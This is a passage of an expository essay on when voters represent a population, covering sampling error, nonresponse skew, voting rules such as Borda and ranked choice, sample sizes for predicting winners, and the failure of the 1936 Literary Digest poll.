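# Whether voters are a fair sample of humanity, and what happens to collective choices when they are not

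## When a group of voters represents a population

Elections, opinion polls and preference surveys combine the choices of some people into one result. Organisers and newspapers tend to attribute that result to a larger group than the one that took part, in phrases such as "the public wants" or "the members have decided". But a count of votes gives the preferences only of those who voted, so a claim about everyone else needs further justification.

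A candidate elected mayor on a turnout of 30 percent is lawfully the mayor, because the law gives the decision to those who vote. Whether the other 70 percent would have chosen the same person is a factual question that the law doesn't address. Two fields are relevant to that question, survey sampling and social choice theory. Survey sampling is the branch of statistics that draws conclusions about a whole population from part of it. *The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009) dates its start to 1895. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

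### From the population to the result

The target population is the group of people whose preferences the organisers want the vote to express. The organisers have to name it first, and *What does it mean to be "representative"?* (2022) calls the word "representative" meaningless unless they do. The sampling frame is the list or channel through which they can reach and invite people, such as an electoral register, a set of telephone numbers or the visitors to a website. Some procedures, often including citizens' assemblies, also build a pool of people who have volunteered or agreed to take part, and draw a smaller panel from it. The sample is the set of people whose answers are counted. The aggregation rule is the procedure, such as majority vote, that turns those answers into one collective choice or ranking.

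Suppose a city council wants to know whether its 200,000 adult residents support a charge on cars entering the centre. One resident, Marta, rents a room and cleans a hospital at night. If the council takes its names from the property-tax register, Marta is not on it, and no later step can include her. If it instead draws 2,000 names at random from a full population register, she has a one in a hundred chance of getting a letter. Even then, she may be asleep when the interviewer rings, or she may throw away the twelve-page questionnaire. If she does answer, she may think the charge applies to buses and tick the wrong box. In *Errors*, Mosteller and Elashoff record a complaint that statisticians have studied the error from random selection so closely that they neglect mistakes of this last kind, which are often larger.

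So Marta can drop out at four points. Only the lottery is harmless, because it is unrelated to what she thinks about car charges. The other three may well be related to it, since tenants may own fewer cars than homeowners, and people who work nights may drive because the buses have stopped.

Nonresponse is the failure of invited people to answer. Self-selection is the broader term for people deciding for themselves whether to take part, as everyone in an open web poll does. Either one distorts the result only when the reason for staying away is related to the preference the organisers want to measure. For example, a long questionnaire about free time would tend to miss people who have little of it.

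### Why a random sample works

In a simple random sample of size n, every group of n people in the population has the same chance of being chosen. This is enough to work out how far the sample's result is likely to be from the population's.

Let p be the share of the population in favour. One person drawn at random is in favour with probability p, and if we score a yes as 1 and a no as 0, the variance of that score is p(1 − p). Variances of independent draws add up, so the total over n draws has variance n·p(1 − p), and the average has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the sample's share and the true one:

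standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For an evenly split question and 1,000 voters, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. About 95 samples in 100 fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, which gives the "plus or minus 3 points" that newspapers print under polls.

The formula leaves out the size of the population, which hardly ever matters. Strictly, it should be included, because each person drawn leaves fewer to draw from. *Reconceptualizing Survey Representativeness for Evaluating and Using Nonprobability Samples* (Fan, 2013) gives the usual correction, which multiplies the variance by (N − n)/N, where N is the population size. With the correction, the margin for 1,000 voters is 2.9 points in a town of 10,000 people, and 3.1 points both in Marta's city and for the eight billion people on Earth. Bethlehem compares this to a cook judging soup by a spoonful. The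 size of the pot makes no difference as long as the soup has been stirred, and drawing voters at random is the equivalent of stirring.

Random sampling has two limits. Halving the error takes four times as many voters, because the error falls with the square root of the number of voters. The guarantee also applies to the long run of samples, and an organiser has only one. Zhao (2020) points out in *Sample representation in the social sciences* that a truly random sample can still happen to contain too many rich people, just as ten flips of a fair coin need not give five heads. The statistician Frederick Stephan conceded in 1939 that talk of the long run gives "little aid and comfort to the victim of a poor draw" (quoted in Chasalow and Levy, 2021, *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*).

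### Skew, which does not shrink

Skew is a systematic difference between the voters and the target population in the preferences at issue. Fan compares random error to the scatter of shots at a target, and a bias such as skew to a badly adjusted gun sight, which moves the whole cluster away from the bull's eye. Adding more voters drawn in the same way does not remove skew.

Suppose a population is evenly split on a proposal. The organisers invite people at random, but 12 percent of supporters reply, compared with 8 percent of opponents.

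| Invited | Answers | In favour, among answers | Margin by the formula | In favour, in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 60% | ±3.0 points | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 60% | ±0.3 points | 50% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 60% | ±0.1 points | 50% |

As a biased survey gets larger, its margin of error shrinks around the wrong number. A cautious reader of the smallest survey might allow for a somewhat larger error than the formula gives and still suspect that the race is close, but the largest survey's result looks beyond dispute. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) makes the same point about people missing from the frame, the list a sample is drawn from, arguing that no sample size can make up for a biased frame.

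If supporters answer at a rate r₁ and opponents at a rate r₀, the expected share in favour among the answers is

p·r₁ / ( p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀ )

and only the ratio of the two rates matters. Rates of 3 and 2 percent give the same 60 percent as rates of 12 and 8, or of 90 and 60. If both camps answer at 10 percent, or both at 1 percent, the formula returns p and there is no skew at all. A low response rate is therefore a warning and no more than that. The trouble is that the answers themselves contain no trace of the ratio. An organiser who sees 600 yeses and 400 noes cannot tell a population at 60 percent with equal response from a population at 50 percent with unequal response, and has to look for evidence somewhere else.

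### What "representative" can mean

Organisers usually meet this worry by calling their sample representative. The American statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller spent a series of papers, beginning in 1979, on what people mean by the word, first outside science and then within it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list six uses from the 1979 papers. "Representative" can be plain praise for the data with no argument behind it. It can mean that no selective force was at work, that the sample is a miniature of the population, that it is a typical or ideal case, or that it covers every relevant group at least once. Or it can be a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer specifies later. (*Statistics and language* counts nine over the series as a whole.)

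Coverage is reasonable to want in a committee, where one good speaker can make a group's case. It helps little in a vote, because the result depends on each group's share of the voters. Three meanings of "representative" matter most for votes, and a sample can satisfy one while failing another.

One way a group of voters can represent a population is by matching its demographics, which is the "miniature" on Kruskal and Mosteller's list. Anders Kiaer, the head of Norway's statistical bureau, built such a miniature in the 1890s. He chose towns and rural municipalities so that regions and main industries had their proper weight, and told his enumerators to visit rich and poor-looking houses as well as middle-class ones. His method met a hostile reception at the International Statistical Institute in 1895. According to Bethlehem, the more lasting problem was that Kiaer could not establish how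 accurate his estimates were.

A group can also be called representative because each person had a known chance of being selected. Arthur Bowley, in London, argued from 1906 for random draws in which everybody has an equal chance. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, then supplied the theory of random sampling and used Italian census data to show that samples hand-picked to resemble the population could produce poor estimates. Chasalow and Levy point out that Neyman shifted the word "representative" to the method of sampling, so a lopsided sample can still come from a representative method. The chances need not be equal, but the organisers must know each person's inclusion probability, the chance of ending up in the sample, and it must be above zero. Someone with a chance of 1 in 20 then counts for 20 people, and someone with a chance of 1 in 100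 counts for 100.

The phrase "counts for" is not fully literal. *On new data sources for the production of official statistics* (2020) describes a population of three people, each with an independent one-half chance of being selected, so that each person selected counts for two. If two are selected, they count for four people, though the population has only three. The method is right only on average over all possible draws. It doesn't cover Marta, who is missing from the tax register, because her chance of selection is zero and no weight can be assigned to her.

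The third meaning is a match in preferences, which is what matters to someone who wants to know the will of a population. *On new data sources for the production of official statistics* finds hardly any textbook that defines representativeness mathematically. The one exception it gives is Bethlehem, who defines it as the distance between the distribution of answers in the sample and in the population. *Adversarial Selection* (2026) uses several such distances, including the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For a yes-or-no question, that gap is the difference between the two yes shares. But computing the distance requires already knowing what the population prefers, which would make the sample unnecessary.

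Demographics are therefore a stand-in, and they can fail, as in this hypothetical example. A town has 10,000 adults, split equally into four groups: women under 50, women 50 and over, men under 50, and men 50 and over. The town is deciding whether to turn a car park into a public garden. In every group, 40 percent of people have no car, and 70 percent of those people favour the garden, compared with 30 percent of car owners. The organisers recruit 200 people with posters at bus stops, taking exactly 50 from each group.

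| Within each age-and-sex group | Town | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,500 | 50 |
| Without a car | 1,000 (40%) | 40 (80%) |
| With a car | 1,500 (60%) | 10 (20%) |
| In favour of the garden | 1,150 (46%) | 31 (62%) |

The sample matches the population exactly on age and sex, but its result on the question is off by 16 percentage points, enough to turn a minority into a majority. Weighting by age and sex would change nothing, because those shares are already right. The organisers needed to match the sample to the population on car ownership, and they could only have known that by understanding what shapes opinion about car parks.

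Statisticians still disagree about how much this should count against matching. Zhao defends matching because real surveys never complete the random draw, since some people refuse to take part. Zhao would rather judge a sample by its balance on the features that matter. The old reply, which Chasalow and Levy trace to the statistician Margaret Hogg, is that unless a sample was drawn at random, its balance on the features we checked supports no conclusion about those we didn't. The town illustrates Hogg's point. But a random draw that nine in ten people ignore is hardly better, and Zhao seems to me right that some judgement about which features are relevant is then unavoidable.

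In practice, that judgement can be loose. Zhao compares three national mental health surveys. The American one adjusted its sample on seven characteristics, the German one on four and the Australian one on none. The American and German surveys included little explanation of their choices.

Even a well-chosen group of voters represents a population only on some questions. Fan took an American telephone survey of 1,959 people, 1,511 of whom used the internet, and compared the internet users with the whole group to test what an online poll would have found. After Fan allowed for chance, the users differed by more than five points on having a job, a high income or a retirement account, and by 18 points on using email. Fan found no demonstrable difference on optimism, region or identification as a Democrat or a liberal. This was a single survey, which oversampled two minorities, and the test could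 not have detected a gap of about a point. Fan concludes that representativeness is specific to each measurement.

### Whose preferences should count

All of this assumes that the target population has already been chosen. For the car charge, the council chose adult residents. It could have chosen only citizens, or added the commuters who would pay the charge or the children who breathe the air. Sampling methods can't determine which population is right, because that depends on who ought to have a say.

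Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three questions about machines that would act on the combined ethical views of society. Standing concerns whose views are included, measurement concerns how the organisers find out what those views are, and aggregation concerns how they combine them. The same division applies to any collective choice. Whether voters represent a population is a question of measurement, which includes sampling and skew. Aggregation can change the outcome even when measurement is perfect. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known rules produce three different winners from the same ballots.

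Standing, or whose views count, has to be decided before a vote. Voting on it would be circular, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. Baum's example is women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere came about when men voted for it. About a quarter of living people are under 15, and almost every election excludes them on the ground that they lack the capacity to judge. Baum thinks this may matter little where parents have a say and care about their children, but worries more about future generations, who have no such proxies and could vastly outnumber everyone alive. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives might speak for small children and others whose preferences are hard to obtain.

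The choice of standing also determines what counts as skew. A survey without teenagers is missing no one if the council's target is adult residents, but its sampling frame is incomplete if the target is everyone who lives in the city. In that case, the result is skewed to the extent that teenagers' views differ from adults' views. The more people the organisers claim to represent, the more people their frame has to reach, and a vote on behalf of all living people would need a way to invite every one of them.

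## A worked election in which a skewed sample changes the winner

A skewed sample changes the winner only if the skew is large enough to overcome the winner's margin in the population. The skew required depends on that margin and on the aggregation rule. A small invented election is enough to work out both effects.

### Two options

Suppose a share p of the population supports option A and everyone else supports B. Let r be the participation ratio, the rate at which A's supporters take part divided by the rate for B's supporters. The earlier formula for the expected share then becomes

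A's share of the votes = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

A wins when pr is greater than 1 − p, that is, when r is greater than (1 − p)/p. A 40 percent minority therefore wins when r is greater than 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

| A's support in the population | Ratio above which A wins |
|---|---|
| 49% | 1.04 |
| 45% | 1.22 |
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 2.33 |
| 10% | 9 |

Even a ratio of nine is easy to reach when hardly anyone takes part. If one in a thousand of B's supporters answers a web poll, A wins if slightly more than nine in a thousand of A's supporters answer it. High turnout limits the ratio. If 90 percent of B's supporters vote, the ratio can't go above 1/0.9, or about 1.11, even if all of A's supporters vote, so a minority smaller than about 47 percent cannot win.

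### Three options

With three options, the winner can also depend on the voting rule. A town of 1,000 adults has to choose one of three sites for a swimming pool. The sites lie along one road, with A at the west end, B in the middle and C towards the east.

| Residents | Adults | Ranking | Turnout | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 400 | A, then B, then C | 80% | 320 |
| East | 350 | C, then B, then A | 40% | 140 |
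| Centre | 250 | B, then C, then A | 40% | 100 |

If the whole town votes under plurality, site A wins because it has the most first choices, 400. But 600 adults prefer B to A, and 650 prefer B to C, so B beats each rival head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner. A loses to both B and C by 600 to 400.

The Borda count gives a site two points for each first place and one for each second place. B wins with 1,250 points, ahead of C with 950 and A with 800. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable options over those supported by a narrower majority. B is broadly acceptable in that nobody in the town ranks it last.

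Western residents are 40 percent of the adults, but they vote at twice the rate of the others, so they make up 57.1 percent of the 560 voters. Plurality still elects A. A also beats both B and C by 320 votes to 240, which makes it the Condorcet winner among the voters, although it lost every head-to-head contest among all the town's adults. Borda still elects B, by 660 points to 640, or 1.179 points per voter to 1.143.

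Suppose western residents take part at r times the rate of everyone else, so that there are 0.4r western voters for every 0.35 eastern and 0.25 central ones. A beats B head to head when 0.4r is greater than 0.6, so the majority result flips at r = 1.5. In the Borda count, A scores 2 × 0.4r, or 0.8r. B scores 0.4r from the west, 0.35 from the east and 2 × 0.25 from the centre, which adds up to 0.4r + 0.85. A overtakes B when 0.4r is greater than 0.85, so the Borda result flips at r = 2.125.

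The skew leaves the plurality winner unchanged only because it favours A, which plurality would have elected anyway. If western residents took part at less than 0.875 times the rate of the others, A would fall behind C.

Another common rule, ranked choice voting, drops the option with the fewest first choices, passes those ballots to their next choice, and repeats until one option is left. The table gives the winner under all four methods.

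| Western participation ratio (r) | Plurality | Head-to-head majority | Borda | Ranked choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | C | B | B | B |
| 1 (no skew) | A | B | B | C |
| 2 | A | A | B | A |
| 2.5 | A | A | A | A |

In the last column, western residents get a result they prefer when fewer of them vote. When everyone takes part equally, B has the fewest first choices and drops out. Its ballots go to C, which then beats A, so ranked choice elects C, which western residents like least. When they take part at half the rate of the others, A drops out first, and its ballots put B, their second choice, ahead of C.

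So a group can gain from being under-represented. In social choice theory, the participation axiom rules this out by requiring that a voter never does better by staying at home. Some voting rules satisfy it when there are few candidates. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) finds that with three candidates, a version of the axiom holds for maximin, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad.

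### Borda is not always the sturdier rule

In the swimming-pool vote, Borda withstood more skew than majority comparison did. This example does not show that Borda is more robust in general.

The Borda winner took more skew to change than the majority winner because Borda counts how far apart voters rank A and B. A western ballot gives A one point more than B. An eastern ballot gives B one point more than A, and a central ballot gives B two points more, so B's average lead outside the west is 0.85/0.6, or about 1.42 points. Multiplying the majority's flipping point of 1.5 by this lead gives Borda's flipping point of 2.125.

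The same shortcut works whenever one group prefers A to B, everyone else prefers B to A, and no third option is in contention. Let a be A's average lead in points on its supporters' ballots, and b be B's average lead on all the other ballots. Then

Borda's flipping point = majority's flipping point × b/a

If b is smaller than a, the Borda winner changes first. A second town also has 1,000 adults. 400 of them rank A first, C second and B last, 300 rank B, then C, then A, and 300 rank B, then A, then C. B is the first choice of 600 people, so it wins under plurality and in every head-to-head contest. It also wins the Borda count, with 1,200 points to 1,100 for A and 700 for C.

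A's supporters now put B last, so a is 2 and b is 1.5. The majority result still flips at a turnout ratio of 1.5, but the Borda result flips at 1.5 × 0.75, or 1.125. If half of A's supporters vote and 40 percent of the others do, the ratio is 1.25, and the three groups cast 200, 120 and 120 ballots. Borda then elects A by 520 points to 480, although 240 of the 440 voters rank B first.

An organiser who wanted to choose in advance the rule less affected by skewed turnout would need to know which group would turn out more heavily and where its members ranked the rival option. With that much knowledge of turnout, they could correct the skew more directly by weighting the ballots.

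### How many random voters are enough

Suppose whether people vote has nothing to do with their preferences, so the voters are a random sample. An organiser who only wants to know who won can ask how many voters it takes to name the right winner. This is simpler than asking how far off the vote share is likely to be, which the standard error measures.

Let m be the gap between two options' shares in the population, so that a 51 to 49 race has m = 0.02. A randomly drawn voter supports the leader with probability (1 + m)/2. The sample can miss the true winner only if the leader's share comes out at least m/2 below its expected value. A Chernoff bound is an inequality that limits how often an average of independent draws lands that far from its expectation, and for n voters it puts the chance at no more than e^(−nm²/2). Setting this equal to the failure chance d that the organiser will accept,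 and solving for n, gives

n = 2 ln(1/d) / m²

With a 2-point margin and d = 0.05, this comes to about 15,000 voters. A 10-point margin needs 600 and a 20-point margin needs 150. Halving the margin quadruples the number of voters needed, but cutting the failure chance from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 at a 2-point margin only raises it from 15,000 to about 34,500.

The formula gives a number of voters that is certainly enough, but fewer will often do. A calculation from the standard error suggests that about 6,800 would be enough for the 2-point race. However, *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (Bhattacharyya and Dey, 2015) shows that any method of querying voters needs a number that grows in proportion to ln(1/d) divided by the square of the margin.

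Bhattacharyya and Dey define the margin of victory as the smallest number of votes that must change to change the winner. Let ε be that number as a share of all votes. In a two-way race, ε is half of m, because moving one vote from the leader to the runner-up closes the gap by two. Their sufficient sample sizes for several voting rules grow as follows, where k is the number of options.

| Rule | Sufficient sample size grows in proportion to |
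|---|---|
| Plurality | ln(1/d) / ε² |
| Borda, approval, maximin | ln(k/d) / ε² |
| Ranked choice | k²(k + ln(1/d)) / ε² |
| Any rule that uses only the share of voters holding each ranking | (k!)² ln(k!/d) / ε² |

The entries in the table don't depend on the size of the population, and the entry for plurality doesn't depend on the number of options either. For Borda and maximin, Bhattacharyya and Dey prove that some growth with the logarithm of k is unavoidable. The entry for ranked choice may be far too high, since their lower bound for it is no higher than the one for plurality.

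The last row is a very cautious fallback. Its constants come from *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) and give a sample of 8.9 million voters for three options, ε = 0.01 and d = 0.05. Applying a Chernoff bound directly to the swimming-pool town gives much smaller numbers. About 80 random voters are enough to find the Borda winner, and about 150 are enough to find the Condorcet winner. Finding the plurality winner takes about 2,400, because A leads C by only five points in first choices.

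Nobody knows the margin before the vote, but *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections* (De, Kar and Sanyal, 2026) describes a method that works without it. The pollster begins with a small sample and a wide tolerance for error. If the gap between the two leading options is large compared with the tolerance, the pollster stops and names the leader. Otherwise the pollster halves the tolerance, draws a larger sample and checks again. Repeating these steps increases the total number of voters polled only by a logarithmic factor. The pollster can also estimate the margin itself to learn how secure the result is. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (Dey and Narahari, 2015) shows that the number of votes this takes also doesn't depend on the population's size.

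The main result in De and colleagues' paper is about elections in which each district chooses a winner by plurality and the candidate who takes the most districts wins overall, as in parliamentary elections in Britain and India. Earlier methods needed samples that grew with 1/ε⁴ when the districts had similar populations, and with 1/ε⁶ when they did not. The new method needs samples that grow with 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms, the earlier method for districts with dissimilar populations would need a trillion interviews, more than the world's population, while the new one would need ten thousand.

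### Elections that turn on one vote

Without a minimum margin, the guarantees disappear, even for random samples. In *Can We Predict the Election Outcome from Sampled Votes?*, Micha and Shah study whether a sample can recover the full order of the options under rules such as Borda, which give points for each position in a voter's ranking. For every such rule except plurality and veto (which counts only last places), they construct elections in which the sample always gives the wrong order, even when it includes all the votes but one.

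For an odd number of voters, the construction starts with two camps of equal size that rank at least seven options in exactly opposite orders. The one remaining voter breaks two of the resulting ties, siding with the first camp on one pair of options and with the second camp on another. A sample gets both pairs right only if it contains that voter and equal numbers from the two camps. Such a sample has an odd number of members, so every sample of even size fails.

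Ranked choice voting has a similar problem. *Sampling Winners in Ranked Choice Voting* (Iceland, Kahng and Saber) gives an election with eight voters and four options in which leaving out any one ballot changes the winner. Multiplying the number of ballots of each type by the same factor produces arbitrarily large elections with the same defect.

These elections depend on exact ties, which are rare in real elections. Iceland and colleagues also drew random samples of ballots from 275 real elections, which had between 143 and 39,401 votes each. On average, ranked choice applied to a sample was one of the best predictors of the ranked-choice winner in the full election, and it became more accurate as the sample grew. The test used only cast ballots, so it provides no evidence about people who didn't vote.

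Micha and Shah simulated elections with 1,000 voters and five options, and tried to predict the full ranking from 30 votes. Their accuracy depended heavily on how much the voters agreed. When the voters' rankings clustered around a common order, the best predictor was right at least 98 percent of the time for every rule they tested. When all 120 possible rankings were equally likely, so that there was hardly any collective preference to find, it was right at most 4 percent of the time.

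### Many issues at once

The results so far concern a single choice, but a legislature or a board settles many questions, and the answers often have to fit together. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) offers a framework for such decisions. Each observation is the view of one person, drawn at random from the population, on one issue, drawn with a probability that reflects its importance. The decision has to be one of a limited set of packages, such as combinations of compatible building projects.

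For yes-or-no issues, a package's score is the share of the population that agrees with it, averaged over the issues according to their importance. Majority voting picks the package that agrees with the most sampled views. The danger is that with many packages on offer, one of them may match the sample by luck. Qiu therefore makes the sample size depend on the variety of the packages, using a quantity from learning theory, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, V. This is the largest number of issues on which the packages on offer include every possible combination of answers. Two party platforms that disagree about everything have V = 1, whereas a free choice on each of 20 issues has V = 20. The sufficient number of sampled views is

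c · V · (ln V + ln(1/ε) + ln(1/d)) / ε²

Here ε is the allowed error in a package's score, and c is a constant that Qiu leaves unspecified. With probability at least 1 − d, the chosen package then scores within 2ε of the best package. The bound is 2ε because the sample may overstate the chosen package's score by up to ε and understate the best package's score by up to ε.

Good sampling doesn't remove the older difficulties of social choice. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and Qiu proves a counterpart for sampled views. When an issue has at least three outcomes and any combination of rankings is allowed, no procedure can at once respect unanimous preferences, rank two outcomes using only people's preferences between those two, and give a firm answer whenever the population is not evenly split.

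For the sample-size guarantee, Qiu assumes that the sampled views follow the population's distribution of views. A jury drawn by lot may come close to this. Qiu also applies the framework to legislatures and company boards, where the assumption seems to me much harder to defend because elected members are not a random draw from the people they represent.

### The guarantees under skew

Every sample size above depends on the same assumption about how the voters were drawn. If the sample is skewed, the mathematics still holds, but it applies to the wrong population.

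A large city could have the same proportions and turnout as the swimming-pool town, where western residents vote at twice the rate of everyone else. B would beat A by 20 points among all residents, but A would beat B by 14.3 points among the ballots cast. If a pollster drew 1,000 of those ballots at random, the Chernoff bound puts the chance that the sample would correctly show B ahead of A below 1 in 25,000. A larger sample would make this even less likely, and with 15,000 ballots the chance is practically zero.

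In a close race, a tiny skew can change the winner. If the majority leads by a margin of m in a two-way race, the minority wins the sample once its participation rate is more than (1 + m)/(1 − m) times the majority's, which is roughly 1 + 2m when m is small. In the 51 to 49 race, that is about 1.04. If 10 percent of the majority and 10.5 percent of the minority reply, the minority wins among those who reply, and the 15,000 voters meant to guarantee the right answer will probably give the wrong one.

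Suppose that on every issue the yes share among the people sampled differs from the population's by at most s. Qiu's guarantee then weakens, placing the chosen package within 2ε + 2s of the best one. A larger sample reduces ε but not s.

An organiser who knows nothing about the missing voters can rarely be sure which option would win if everyone voted. Micha and Shah give an example in which 49 of 100 voters have been heard from and all prefer one option, but the other 51 might all prefer the alternative. They consider that unlikely and assume that the votes come from a random draw. They leave for future work the case in which each voter has their own probability of taking part.

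## The Literary Digest poll of 1936

In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine, ran a postal poll on the presidential election and received more than two million responses. The poll put the Republican Alf Landon, governor of Kansas, comfortably ahead of President Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat. Roosevelt won the election by 24 percentage points.

People had reason to trust the magazine. *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll* recounts that it began polling by post in five states in 1916 and went nationwide in 1924. It correctly predicted the winner of all five presidential elections from 1916 to 1932. The polls were also good business, since every ballot came with a subscription form, according to the website History Matters. In 1932 James Farley, chairman of the Democratic National Committee, called the poll's gigantic sample "conclusive evidence"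 that the country wanted a change of government. In August 1936 the editors promised to predict the popular vote "to within a fraction of 1 percent", The New Republic reports.

### The forecast and the result

The magazine mailed about ten million postcard ballots. Its staff addressed more than a quarter of a million envelopes a day by hand (Lohr and Brick, 2017, quoted in *The Xbox before its time*, 2021). Most of the names came from telephone directories and car registers, and the rest from club rosters, voter rolls, city directories, mail-order lists and occupational records. *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) finds that the magazine did not use its own subscribers, though some textbooks say it did. Almost 2.4 million ballots came back, about 24 percent. The editors printed the counts "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted".

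| | Landon | Roosevelt |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots returned | 1,293,669 | 972,897 |
| Share of all ballots returned | 54% | 41% |
| Share of the popular vote | 36.5% | 60.8% |
| Electoral votes forecast | 370 | 161 |
| Electoral votes won | 8 | 523 |

If we leave out the minor candidates, Landon had 57.1 percent in the poll and 37.5 percent in the election, an error of 19.6 points. A random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point.

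George Gallup, who had founded the American Institute of Public Opinion the year before, correctly predicted the winner with a far smaller sample. One source that Lusinchi cites puts it at 125,000 people. Gallup set quotas by state, area of residence, sex, age, income and party preference, and left interviewers to find people who filled them. Time listed his forecast that week as 40 states and 477 electoral votes for Roosevelt.

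But Gallup's poll was skewed too. It gave Roosevelt 55.7 percent of the two-party vote, and he won 62.5 percent. A random sample of 125,000 would have had a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so chance can't explain a miss of 6.8. Gallup later conceded that his sample had too few people with low incomes. He still named the right winner because Roosevelt's lead was larger than the error.

### Was the mailing list to blame?

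The usual explanation of the failure, which Gallup promoted for decades, is that the sampling frame was bound to favour Landon because people with telephones and cars were well off during the Depression, and well-off people voted Republican.

The editors rejected this at once. In Chicago, Scranton and Allentown they had mailed ballots to between a third and all of the registered voters, and Landon had led there as well. In Chicago only one in five replied, most of them Republicans. The editors asked in print why so few had replied and why most of those were Republicans, but they didn't connect the two facts. They had come closer in 1932, when they wrote that ballots in Massachusetts and Rhode Island had "failed to come back in adequate quantity from large bodies of Democratic voters".

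Better evidence came from a May 1937 survey by Gallup's institute. Don Cahalan, a master's student at the University of Iowa, had asked it to include three questions about the *Digest* poll. Interviewers asked 2,945 people whether they had received a ballot, whether they had returned it, and whether they had changed their minds between then and the election. They also recorded how people said they had voted, and whether they had a car or a telephone. Cahalan and his supervisor published results in 1939, but these drew little notice. Peverill Squire, apparently unaware of their article, analysed the same survey in *Why the 1936 Literary Digest Poll Failed* (1988).

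Squire found that 61 percent of people with a car, a telephone or both had voted for Roosevelt. The survey contained too many Roosevelt voters and too many owners, so Lusinchi later weighted the answers to match the election result and national ownership figures.

| | Estimated share of voters | For Roosevelt, unweighted | For Roosevelt, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and telephone | 27.3% | 54.9% | 46.4% |
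| Car only | 29.7% | 67.6% | 59.2% |
| Telephone only | 5.8% | 69.5% | 61.9% |
| Neither | 37.2% | 79.1% | 72.5% |

Car and telephone owners liked Roosevelt less than other people did, as the textbooks say, but they were not a Republican bloc. After weighting, he still has 53.9 percent among owners as a group. They were also nearly two thirds of the voters, which makes it hard to describe them as a wealthy few.

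Among people who had received a ballot, Roosevelt's unweighted share of the two-party vote was 48.5 percent for those who said they had returned it and 66.1 percent for the rest. Squire concluded that the magazine would at least have named the right winner if everyone had replied. He attributed 11 points of the error to the mailing list and 7 to nonresponse.

Lusinchi reverses the order, attributing 5.9 points of the error to the list and 13.7 to nonresponse. He estimates that Roosevelt had 56.6 percent support across the whole list, and that nearly a third of Landon's supporters replied, compared with under a fifth of Roosevelt's.

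We can compare the two causes using the participation ratio from the swimming-pool election. Landon won 37.5 percent of the two-party vote, so he could lead the poll only if it over-represented his voters relative to Roosevelt's by a factor of more than 62.5/37.5, or 1.67. On Lusinchi's figures, the list contributed a factor of 1.28 and the unequal replies one of 1.74. Multiplied together, they give 2.22, which raises Landon's share from 37.5 percent to the 57.1 percent that the magazine reported. The unequal replies alone would have put him at 51 percent, while the list alone would have left Roosevelt well ahead.

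### How far to trust people's memories

These figures are based on what people remembered, or claimed, six months after the election. Of those who recalled getting a ballot, 64 percent said they had returned it, but the actual return rate nationwide was 24 percent.

Lusinchi treats the excess as a sampling fault. On this view, Gallup's interviewers happened to talk to too many people who really had replied, so those people should be given less weight. There is no record of how the people who didn't reply had voted, so he uses the repliers' correction factors for them, which he calls a compromise.

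False memory would explain the excess equally well, and a second survey makes that explanation look likely. In the winter after the election, Cahalan telephoned a random sample of 693 people from the magazine's own list for Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and reached 80 percent of them. If 24 percent of the sample had replied to the poll, they could have made up at most 30 percent of the people he reached, but 59 percent said they had sent the ballot in. Unless people in Cedar Rapids replied at a much higher rate than the rest of the country, many of those who said so were wrong.

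If false memory accounts for the excess in the national survey too, Lusinchi's reweighting is a mistake. Roosevelt's unweighted share among everyone who recalled receiving a ballot was 54.8 percent. The survey overstated his two-party vote by about 4 points overall, so the corrected share is roughly 51 percent. The mailing list then accounts for about 12 points of the error and nonresponse for about 8, close to Squire's split. Neither alone would have been quite enough to put Landon ahead.

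I don't think the survey can settle which cause was larger. It is much safer to conclude that nonresponse did serious damage, because the results from the three cities don't depend on anyone's memory. Roosevelt carried both Illinois and Pennsylvania, yet the ballots returned by registered voters there favored Landon.

### Repairing the forecast with the 1932 vote

The postcards had no questions about age, income or occupation, so nobody could have weighted the returns by demographics. Weighting might not have helped much anyway, because even among people with both a car and a telephone, Lusinchi estimates that 34.5 percent of Landon's supporters replied, compared with 16.9 percent of Roosevelt's. Landon's supporters also replied at higher rates in the other three ownership groups, though those differences could have been due to chance. Lusinchi thinks they replied more because the poll gave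 people who hated the New Deal, Roosevelt's economic programme, a chance to say so.

The postcards included a question about how people had voted in 1932. Lohr and Brick used the answers to weight the returns, with arithmetic available at the time. Chance and colleagues repeat the calculation. Among respondents who reported a 1932 vote, 50.7 percent said they had voted Republican, compared with 39.7 percent of actual voters that year. Each ballot from a 1932 Republican voter therefore counts as 39.7/50.7, or 0.78, of a vote. Democratic voters were underrepresented, so each of their ballots counts as 1.20 votes. People who reported no 1932 vote got separate weights, which also favoured Roosevelt.

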